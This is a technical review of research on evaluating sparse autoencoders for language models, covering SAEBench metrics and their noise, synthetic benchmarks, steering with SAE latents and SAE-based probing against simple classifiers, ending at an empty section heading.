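*RAVEL* is the causal editing test. The SAE encodes the words "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a training procedure learns which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. A reference method that could learn its own directions for the task scored 0.87.

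An edit can succeed by making a large change to only a few of the latents that carry a concept. Karvonen and colleagues designed two stricter tests that set latents to zero. This removes a concept only if the chosen latents contain all of it.

*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. If it learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, it will rely partly on gender. The test then sets to zero the *N* latents most associated with gender and tries the classifier on a balanced set, which includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

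$$\frac{A_{\text{zeroed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where each $A$ is an accuracy on the balanced set. Suppose the biased classifier gets 60% right, rising to 75% with the latents at zero, and a classifier trained without the bias gets 90%. The score is 15/30 = 0.5.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, with a separate classifier for each. Setting the *N* latents that matter most for architects to zero should make the architect classifier less accurate without affecting the others. If its accuracy falls by 20 percentage points and the others' accuracy falls by an average of 3, the score is 0.17.

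Both scores depend on *N*. Karvonen and colleagues tried values from 5 to 500 and used 20 for their main results because a person could still inspect that many latents. Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting.

### Matryoshka SAEs and wider dictionaries

The design that stood out was the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. An ordinary SAE only has to reconstruct activations with its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE also has to do so with the first few latents alone, then with a larger group that includes them, and so on. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, give the loss as a sum over these nested dictionaries. Leaving out a term that revives unused latents, it is

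$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left( \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda S_m \right)$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty.

The earlier example of pigs and mammals shows why this discourages absorption. Of ten mammal tokens, eight have the activation $(1,0)$ and two, which are about pigs, have $(1,1)$. In this example, the inner dictionary contains only the "mammal" latent. If that latent is active on pigs, the inner dictionary returns $(1,0)$ for them, and the total squared error is 2. If the pig latent has absorbed the mammal direction, the inner dictionary returns $(0,0)$ for pigs, and the error is 4. Absorption leaves two fewer active latents in the inner dictionary and two fewer in the full one, which lowers the L0 penalty by $4\lambda$. Because it also raises the error by 2, it reduces the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above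 0.5. In an ordinary SAE, it reduces the loss for any positive $\lambda$.

Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but separated concepts better. In the largest dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 between about 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and best or nearly best on sparse probing. They led by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. Their advantage often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and on Pythia-160M they had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work.

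Reconstruction also poorly predicted how the other designs did on other metrics. Gated SAEs scored better on loss recovered than "p-anneal" SAEs, which use a different sparsity penalty, but did worse on absorption. The original ReLU design scored worst of all on loss recovered, but ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 did best on sparse probing with one latent.

Increasing dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved legibility and loss recovered in every design. But absorption got worse, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, and SCR scores fell in most of the other designs. This is probably because a wide SAE splits a general concept into many narrow latents, so the 20 latents most associated with gender cover less of what the model represents about gender. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the cause was that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger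 dictionary, but SCR still tended to fall as dictionaries grew when they zeroed more latents. However, they trained all sizes on the same amount of text, so the widest SAEs may have been less fully trained.

Two results were early reasons for caution about the metrics. In a test version of SAEBench from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other designs. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They concluded that the earlier ReLU SAEs had looked good because many of their latents never activated. They also compared SAEs for a trained model with SAEs for the same model with random weights, and the random model's SAEs scored higher on TPP. They warned against reading much into this because the classifiers that TPP damages were already less accurate on the random model.

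### Running the same test twice

Chanin's audit first checks whether the same SAE gets the same score each time. Chanin ran each test five times on one of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which has 65,000 latents and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only the random seed changed between runs, which affects, for example, which latents the legibility test samples.

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a metric over such runs. If two SAEs get one run each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so Chanin uses the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which puts the 95% limit at 2.78 standard deviations instead of the usual 1.96. The *minimum reliable difference* is then

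$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

Two SAEs with the same true score would differ by more than this only about 5% of the time.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Legibility | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, five datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
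| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, *N* = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP at *N* = 10, the average score was 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The minimum reliable difference is about 0.039, which is larger than the average score, so one run could not reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scored zero.

RAVEL's score is steady partly because it averages the rate of successful edits with the rate at which other facts survive. Each rate had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, but the average barely moved because runs with more successful edits also did more damage to other facts.

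By Chanin's formula, averaging three runs per SAE lowers the threshold to about $2.3\,s$, and averaging five lowers it to about $1.5\,s$. (The audit's appendix gives $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, which are too low.) But even a difference well above the threshold only shows that these two SAEs score differently. Another pair of the same two designs, trained from different random initializations, might rank in the opposite order.

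The best of Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines came within 0.03 of trained SAEs on both one-latent probing and legibility. The probing gap is below the threshold of 0.035, so by this standard it could be noise, but the legibility gap is above its threshold of 0.016, so it should be real.

Neither conclusion is secure, because the SAEs and the set-ups differ. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own BatchTopK SAEs for the same layer, while the thresholds come from a JumpReLU SAE. One-latent probing was less noisy on three other public SAEs that Chanin tested, and the same formula gives them thresholds between about 0.012 and 0.024, all below a gap of 0.03. But scores also vary between training runs. The scores of the three trained SAEs behind the 0.03 gap had a standard deviation of 0.026, about three times Chanin's figure for rerunning the test.

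The legibility threshold of 0.016 assumes a sample of 1,000 latents. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200, in a single run. When Chanin also sampled 200, on a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, the standard deviation was 0.010. With that standard deviation, the threshold is about 0.04, which is larger than the gap.

Neither gap clearly exceeds the noise, so trained SAEs may be slightly better or no better on these two metrics. The larger probing test, *sae-probes*, could narrow this down because it uses 113 datasets instead of five and its threshold for one latent is only 0.004.

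### Scores during training

A good metric should also improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Sparse probing, legibility and RAVEL scores rose for all four. TPP fell for all four at *N* = 50 and above. SCR also fell at large *N*, and for the two BatchTopK SAEs it fell even at *N* = 10. Using TPP or SCR at these settings to decide when to stop training would therefore mean stopping early.

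This is strong evidence against the metrics only if training makes SAEs better at what SCR and TPP test. Reconstruction improves with training, but absorption lowers the training loss, so longer training could make an SAE worse at keeping a concept within a few latents. A falling SCR score might then reflect a real decline. Checking this requires SAEs whose true quality is known.

Chanin also tested whether different metrics rank SAEs similarly. For the four SAEs above, which differ in design and sparsity, the rankings by different metrics had an average correlation of 0.44. For a second set of four Matryoshka SAEs, which differed only in how many inner dictionaries each training step used, the average was 0.08, or practically no agreement. In that set, the rankings by one-latent and ten-latent sparse probing had a correlation of −0.4. Any single correlation is crude with only four SAEs to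 rank, but the averages cover 30 scores for the first set and 17 for the second.

The second set contains the kind of SAEs that researchers usually compare when tuning a design. Chanin trained each of these four variants from three random starts, so the effect of the variant can be separated from that of the start. For one-latent sparse probing, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation in scores, the random start for 71%, and fluctuation during training for the rest. Only seven of 34 scores gave a reliable signal about the variant. Four of these measured basic properties of the SAE, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents in use. The other three were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes.

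These numbers would look the same if the four variants were equally good, in which case a good metric should fail to separate them. Reconstruction error did rank them consistently, but that ranking is weak evidence of the quality of their latents. The experiment does show that, on most of these metrics, someone who trains each variant once and picks the highest score is mainly picking a lucky random start. All of the training results come from one layer of one model. Chanin also notes that the first set had only one training run per SAE, and that the 300 million tokens used for the second may be too few for the scores to settle.

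### SynthSAEBench

To test whether a metric tracks true quality, Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the artificial data that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had built for comparing SAE designs. It contains 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. About two thirds of the features are arranged in trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and siblings such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal" are never active together. Some features are active on up to 40% of samples and others on about one in 2,000. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

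Two scores measure quality directly, since the true features are known. The *direction score* pairs each latent with a different true feature, using the pairing with the best overall match, and averages the pairs' cosine similarities. The *detection score* is the latents' average F1 score when each is used to detect its closest feature.

Matryoshka SAEs scored best on both measures of quality in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's comparison despite poor reconstruction, which matches the pattern in SAEBench. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to best fit whatever is still unexplained, had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on both measures. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. Their extra flexibility let them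 use accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error.

However, the ranking of designs depends on the data. TopK SAEs did much better than Matryoshka SAEs on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, where no feature implied another and the inner dictionaries had no general concepts to learn. How well Matryoshka SAEs do on a real model probably depends on how much of its knowledge is hierarchical.

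For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven sparsity levels, and built artificial versions of three SAEBench metrics. A probing task, for example, was to tell whether feature 1,347 was active. RAVEL and legibility have no artificial version because RAVEL requires a language model to edit and legibility requires text to describe. The table shows how each metric's ranking of the 35 SAEs correlated with their true quality, for features common enough that the SAEs had room to learn them.

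| Metric | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either kind of quality. Sparse probing succeeds because it tracks the direction score, even though it never uses the latents' directions. However, its accuracy saturates. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

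With *N* = 500 latents zeroed, better SAEs tend to get lower SCR scores. At *N* = 10, the scores correlate well with SAE quality, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features. A plausible reason, which the audit does not test, is that a perfect SAE keeps the unwanted concept in one or two latents, so zeroing ten removes at least eight others, some of which the classifier may need. If an SAE spreads the concept over ten latents, zeroing those ten removes no others. The larger *N* is, the more this would favour the worse SAE.

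At large *N*, SCR falls as SAE quality rises, even when the quality is known. This also weakens the explanation that SCR falls during training because the SAEs actually get worse.

The evidence on TPP is more mixed than Chanin's advice to avoid it suggests. At *N* = 10 it fails. At *N* = 500 it correlates at 0.60 with the direction score, which would count as a success, but TPP also fell during training at that setting. The main reason for doubt is that the correlation at *N* = 500 was higher, at 0.71, in a control test on rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn. This is a problem because TPP is meant to test how well an SAE separates its concepts, so it should not work best on concepts the SAE lacks.

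SynthSAEBench is only one guess at what a model's features are like, and the results depend on its details. The correlation between SCR at *N* = 10 and the direction score ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across three variations of the data. Each correlation comes from five SAEs and one set of tasks, so some of that range is chance. Chanin also acknowledges that good results on artificial data cannot show that a metric is right for language models.

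### Which SAEBench results hold up

The most secure finding is that better reconstruction does not reliably mean a better SAE. It does not depend on SCR or TPP alone, and the Matching Pursuit result confirms it in a setting where the true features are known.

The case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker than it first appeared, since SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics in their favour. Sparse probing was a third, but its scores for the different designs fell within a narrow range. The other two were RAVEL, whose validity nobody has tested on known features, and absorption, which the audit left out because it diagnoses a single defect. Nested dictionaries discourage that defect directly, so a good absorption score is stronger evidence that they work as intended than that they are better overall. The results on SynthSAEBench support the Matryoshka design independently of all these metrics, at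 least for hierarchical features. The SCR evidence also has some value. Karvonen and colleagues, who reported that the ranking of designs broke down at *N* = 500, used *N* = 20. In a small check by Chanin with 15 SAEs, SCR still correlated positively with quality at that setting.

The effects of dictionary size also appear in Chanin's reruns, which include two Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer, one with 16,000 latents and one with 65,000. The larger SAE has a higher average legibility score (0.839 versus 0.820) but a lower SCR at *N* = 10 (0.174 versus 0.287). Both differences exceed the minimum reliable difference, so the scores do move in opposite directions. The meaning of the fall in SCR is less certain, and the rise in absorption is better evidence that wide dictionaries separate concepts less well.

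Small differences between similar designs are the least trustworthy. Karvonen and colleagues had already found it hard to tell most designs apart on their metrics, and they advised comparing SAEs across a range of sparsities instead of at a single sparsity level. The audit suggests that each design also needs several training runs.

Giving up SCR and TPP makes it harder to detect latents with the wrong directions. In another check, Chanin shuffled the directions of a Gemma Scope SAE among its latents, so that each latent was active at the right times but added the wrong vector to the reconstruction. SCR and TPP dropped to about zero, and RAVEL dropped from 0.70 to 0.29. The scores for legibility and both kinds of sparse probing stayed the same because they don't depend on the directions. Without SCR and TPP, RAVEL is the only audited metric that can detect wrong directions, and SAEBench's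 version of it has test data for only one model, Gemma 2 2B.

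## Whether legible features are better for steering a model

A latent's direction matters most to someone who wants to use it to change what a model writes. *Steering* with an SAE latent means adding a multiple of its direction to the activation while the model runs:

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha m v$$

Here $v$ is the latent's direction, $m$ is its highest recorded activation, and $\alpha$ is the *steering factor*, which sets the strength of the steering. With $x = (3,4)$, $v = (1,0)$, $m = 5$ and $\alpha = 2$, the steered activation is $(13,4)$. Templeton and colleagues used a similar method to make Claude 3 Sonnet bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers usually pick latents for steering by their descriptions, which assumes that steering with a latent people can describe will produce what the description names.

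### How AxBench scores steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark that compares SAE steering with other ways of getting a model to include a concept in its answers. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contains the concept ($C$), whether it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

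$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Suppose the concept is baseball and the instruction asks for a poem. A fluent poem with an awkward mention of baseball gets 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. A fluent poem without baseball gets 0, 2 and 2. The ordinary average would be 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0, because $1/C$ grows without limit as $C$ approaches zero. A model that only repeats "baseball" also scores 0 overall, because its fluency score is 0. Steering can therefore fail by being too weak or too strong, so Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering factors for each concept on five instructions and scored the best one on five others.

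The benchmark uses 500 concepts at each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Each concept is Neuronpedia's description of an SAE latent. The benchmark also measures how well each method detects a concept in text, scored by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three versions | – | 0.615 to 0.741 |
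| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to produce the concept | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means: average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| The SAE latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| The SAE latent that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

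The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for an answer rated 1 on every criterion. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers got a zero on one or more criteria.

Good detection did not guarantee good steering. Difference in means, ReFT-r1 and the linear probe detected concepts about equally well, but their steering scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.54. Choosing a different latent by its performance on labelled examples improved detection a lot and made steering slightly worse.

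*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) independently compared SAEs with other methods on four models and also found that prompting worked better. Interventions on activations often made the text less coherent. Bhalla and colleagues attributed the SAEs' weaker results partly to errors in the latents' descriptions, and Wu and colleagues likewise thought that shallow descriptions had limited SAEs. If a latent's description is wrong, the latent can steer well and still score zero for the concept.

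### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. They began with the *logit lens*, which passes a latent's direction straight through the model's final step to see which tokens it would make more likely. They took the top 20 tokens for each latent and computed two scores:

- The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also on this list.
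- The *output score* is how much the probability of the best-ranked token on the list rises when they strongly amplify the latent after the words "In my experience,". (They also weight the probability by the token's rank, which makes little difference near the top.)

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of the first half of the model, and high output scores of the last third. For example, one latent in an early layer was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at moderate strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

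Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B and kept only the latents with high output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

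They report a two- to threefold improvement over the original AxBench numbers, but compared with their own rerun, selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the rest of the improvement.

The comparison also favours the selected latents. Each AxBench concept comes with one latent, so discarding a latent discards its concept. The SAE average then covers only the concepts that passed the filter, while the averages for LoRA and prompting cover all of them. In a separate sample of latents from every layer, an output score threshold of only 0.01 excluded about 60%. The filter doesn't help someone who needs to steer towards an excluded concept.

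Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched latents to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches per forum. On several forums, steering with these latents worked about as well as LoRA but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting hard to match because developers train models to follow instructions.

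Jørgensen and Hansen's method also used a minimum output score, but removing it made only a modest difference. Latents chosen only because they were active on posts about a topic mostly did make the model write about that topic. This is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' view that a latent's activations are a poor guide to how well it steers. Their input score may partly explain the conflict, because it compares lists of tokens and does not measure how well a latent tracks a topic. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches, and their simple tags made the task easier for prompting as well as steering.

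### Legibility and steering across 90 SAEs

None of these experiments tests whether SAEs with better legibility scores are better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five SAE designs and six sparsity levels. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents, scored their legibility with SAEBench's detection test, and averaged the scores. They then steered with the same latents, using the descriptions from the legibility test as AxBench concepts.

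To compare the two rankings they used *Kendall's tau*, which considers every pair of items and asks whether the two measures put them in the same order. Take four SAEs:

| SAE | Legibility | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.14 |

There are six pairs. The measures disagree about A and B, since A is more legible but B steers better, and about C and D. They agree about the other four. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

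$$\tau = \frac{4 - 2}{6} \approx 0.33$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues used $\tau_b$, a version that corrects for ties.

Across all 90 SAEs, tau was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

| L0 | Tau, all sampled latents | Tau, after selecting latents for steering |
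|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| All 90 SAEs | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Each row for a single L0 covers only 15 SAEs, so the values are imprecise. Before selection, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.87 at an L0 of 50 and from −0.59 to 0.16 at an L0 of 520. The six values average 0.17, with an interval that includes zero. Part of the overall association may therefore come from sparsity affecting both scores rather than from legibility.

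Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparser SAEs did not steer much better. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, although Jørgensen and Hansen present the two as conflicting. Wang and colleagues' result is about how closely legibility tracks steering, not how well sparse SAEs steer.

Noise probably weakens the measured association. Each SAE's steering score averages about 500 answers, most of which must have scored zero. If 10% of answers score 1.4 and the rest score 0, the standard error is at least 0.02. This error is large compared with the differences between SAEs. The averages for the 15 combinations of model and design ranged only from 0.11 to 0.19 before selection.

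### The most effective steering latents

Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with little effect on the output obscured the true relationship. They therefore selected latents that, when amplified, cause a large change in the model's confidence in its next token, in either direction. The simplest version of their measure, which worked best, is the change in $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely token. If amplifying a latent raises $p$ from 0.2 to 0.8, the change is $0.22 - 1.61 = -1.39$.

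This selection more than doubled the average steering score in each model. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the score rose from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 using Arad and colleagues' output score. The 52.52% advantage over the output score reported in the abstract is the difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over unselected latents. Relative to the results from selecting by output score, the advantage averages about 30%.

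After selection, tau fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues conclude that legibility does not predict which SAEs have the best steering latents.

The range of the SAEs' steering scores grew after selection, with averages for the 15 combinations of model and design running from 0.14 to 0.52. Selection therefore did not weaken the correlation in the usual way, by narrowing the range of the measure selected on. Two details of the method are more likely to have weakened it. First, Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents per SAE, some with only one to five members, and kept the group that steered best. The highest of several noisy scores depends partly on luck. Second, they compared these scores with the average legibility of each SAE's original 100 latents rather than that of the selected ones. The drop in tau therefore does not show that legibility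 is irrelevant among strong steering latents.

In a more direct test in the same study, Wang and colleagues steered with only the most legible 10% of latents. The average score fell by 35% in Gemma 2 2B and 19% in Gemma 2 9B, but rose by 10% in Qwen 2.5 3B. Picking the most legible latents within an SAE therefore mostly made steering worse, even though SAEs with higher average legibility tended to steer better. This suggests that the association across SAEs comes from something that affects the whole SAE, such as its sparsity, rather than from legible latents being better at steering.

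### Possible reasons for the weak link

Steering depends on a latent's direction, which legibility scores ignore. Chanin showed this with an SAE whose directions were shuffled. In an ordinary SAE, training ties a latent's direction to when the latent is active, because the direction has to help reconstruct the activations then. But adding the direction still may not make the model write about the latent's concept.

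*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) measured the angle between directions that detect a property and directions that control a model's behavior. One direction perfectly separated real entities from invented ones, but it was about 83° from the direction that made the model refuse to answer, so adding 10 units of the first moves the activation only about 1.2 units along the second. However, for the choice between plain JSON and JSON inside a formatted block, a single direction both detected the format and changed it.

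How well steering works depends on the concept. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared 24 families of concepts and found that steering worked when a concept was aligned with the model's output. In Llama 8B, steering towards a continent raised the target's probability by 0.77, while steering on whether a number is odd or even typically changed it by less than 0.01.

Some descriptions also make poor steering targets. The description of one latent in Wang and colleagues' test set referred to the word "from" and contexts that imply distance. Such latents easily get good legibility scores, but it is unclear what successful steering would look like in an answer. If many of the most legible latents stand for single words, this could explain why the most legible latents steered worse than average, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

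Language models also judge both legibility and steering, which can bias the association between them in either direction. Both tests use the same description, the legibility test as its prediction rule and the steering test as its target, so a bad description lowers both scores and creates a positive association even if the latents are equally good. Random mistakes by the judge weaken the association instead. Jørgensen and Hansen saw several answers that matched the concept but got a concept rating of 0, which sets the whole score to zero.

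*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) cites a check in which five people each rated 30 AxBench answers. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge was about as reliable as one more person, but the people did not agree closely with one another.

### How much a weak link is worth

Ignoring ties, the share of pairs on which two rankings agree is $(1 + \tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.298 means that the more legible of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. Among the sparsest SAEs, it was about 77%. Someone choosing between two SAEs with no other information should therefore pick the more legible one. But within an SAE, choosing latents by legibility was mostly worse than not selecting them at all.

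Researchers also need a proxy less here, because a rough test of a latent's effect on the output takes little compute. Wang and colleagues' confidence measure takes two runs of the model on a short phrase and doesn't require a judge. Even the SAE's weights help somewhat. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used only how closely a latent's direction resembles its neighbours' to predict how strongly they would have to steer with it. The rank correlation reached 0.55 in magnitude, though the prediction was weaker in deep layers.

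## Probing tasks where simple classifiers beat sparse autoencoders

AxBench tested detection as well as steering, but it took its concepts from descriptions of the SAE's latents. Two studies from early 2025 tested detection on concepts that people had chosen for other reasons, and compared SAEs with the simple classifiers researchers would otherwise use.

Both teams expected SAEs to do well in difficult conditions. A linear probe has a weight for each of an activation's thousands of dimensions, so when its training examples are few or unrepresentative, it can fit them by relying on accidental patterns. A probe limited to a few latents has fewer ways to do this. If each latent stands for a real concept, the probe should also keep working on unfamiliar text. These advantages might outweigh the information an SAE loses.

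### 113 classification tasks

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether an athlete plays basketball, whether a headline ran on the front page, or whether one statement follows from another. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents, picked by the same rule as in SAEBench. They compared these with five standard methods trained on the original activations, including logistic regression (the usual linear probe), nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

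They wanted to know whether someone who already has the five standard methods would benefit from adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with SAE probes included. They call this design the "quiver of arrows". Suppose three methods have these scores on one task:

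| Method | Validation AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Adding the SAE probe lowers the score from 0.89 to 0.88 because the procedure then picks it over logistic regression.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected no benefit here. They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

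| Condition | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Little data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples |
| Class imbalance | Between 5% and 95% of examples positive |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with altered test texts, for example in another language, or about cartoon characters instead of historical figures |

In the last two conditions, the validation data does not resemble the test data, so picking a method by its validation score makes little sense. For these conditions, the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAE probes gave no average improvement in any of the four conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression on shifted test data.

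With very few examples, most methods had perfect validation scores, and the procedure broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. So at the smallest sizes, the procedure largely compared SAE probes directly with standard methods, and SAE probes still showed no meaningful advantage.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity. Their probing performance was slightly better too, but the trend was not statistically significant. (Researchers still use the 113 tasks to score new SAEs, for example in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).)

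### Wins that disappeared

In an earlier post, the two lead authors reported that SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels call the final results substantially more negative. They say SAEs repeatedly seemed to win until someone tried a stronger baseline or a stricter comparison.

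One apparent win for SAE probes, on very noisy datasets, came from choosing the best method by its test score. Adding a method can then never lower the result. Suppose an SAE probe and a baseline are equally good, and each test score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The higher of the two scores will on average be $0.02/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.011$ too high, so adding the SAE probe seems to help. When Kantamneni and Engels chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably pick the better method.

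SAE probes also seemed to beat the baseline when both used every token of a text instead of just the last. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a dataset about biological weapons. They took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text (*max-pooling*) and, for the baseline, did the same with each coordinate of the original activations.

Max-pooling suits latents better than coordinates. A latent for phone numbers has a high maximum if a phone number appears anywhere, which is what a detector needs. But two tokens with activations $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$ have a coordinate-wise maximum of $(3,4)$, an activation that neither token had. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a baseline that learns which tokens matter:

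$$\sum_t w_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines each token's weight, and the learned vector $v$ measures the concept.

SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the latents raised this share to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text and both sides could choose between pooled and last-token versions. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a sample of 60 datasets, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. With either total, each change involves only a handful of datasets.

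Differences in baseline strength may explain why other researchers reached more positive conclusions. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that some favourable results for SAE classifiers came from comparisons with last-token baselines. They add that nobody can attribute the whole disagreement to the choice of baseline without matching the models, data and classifiers.

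### Detecting harmful intent

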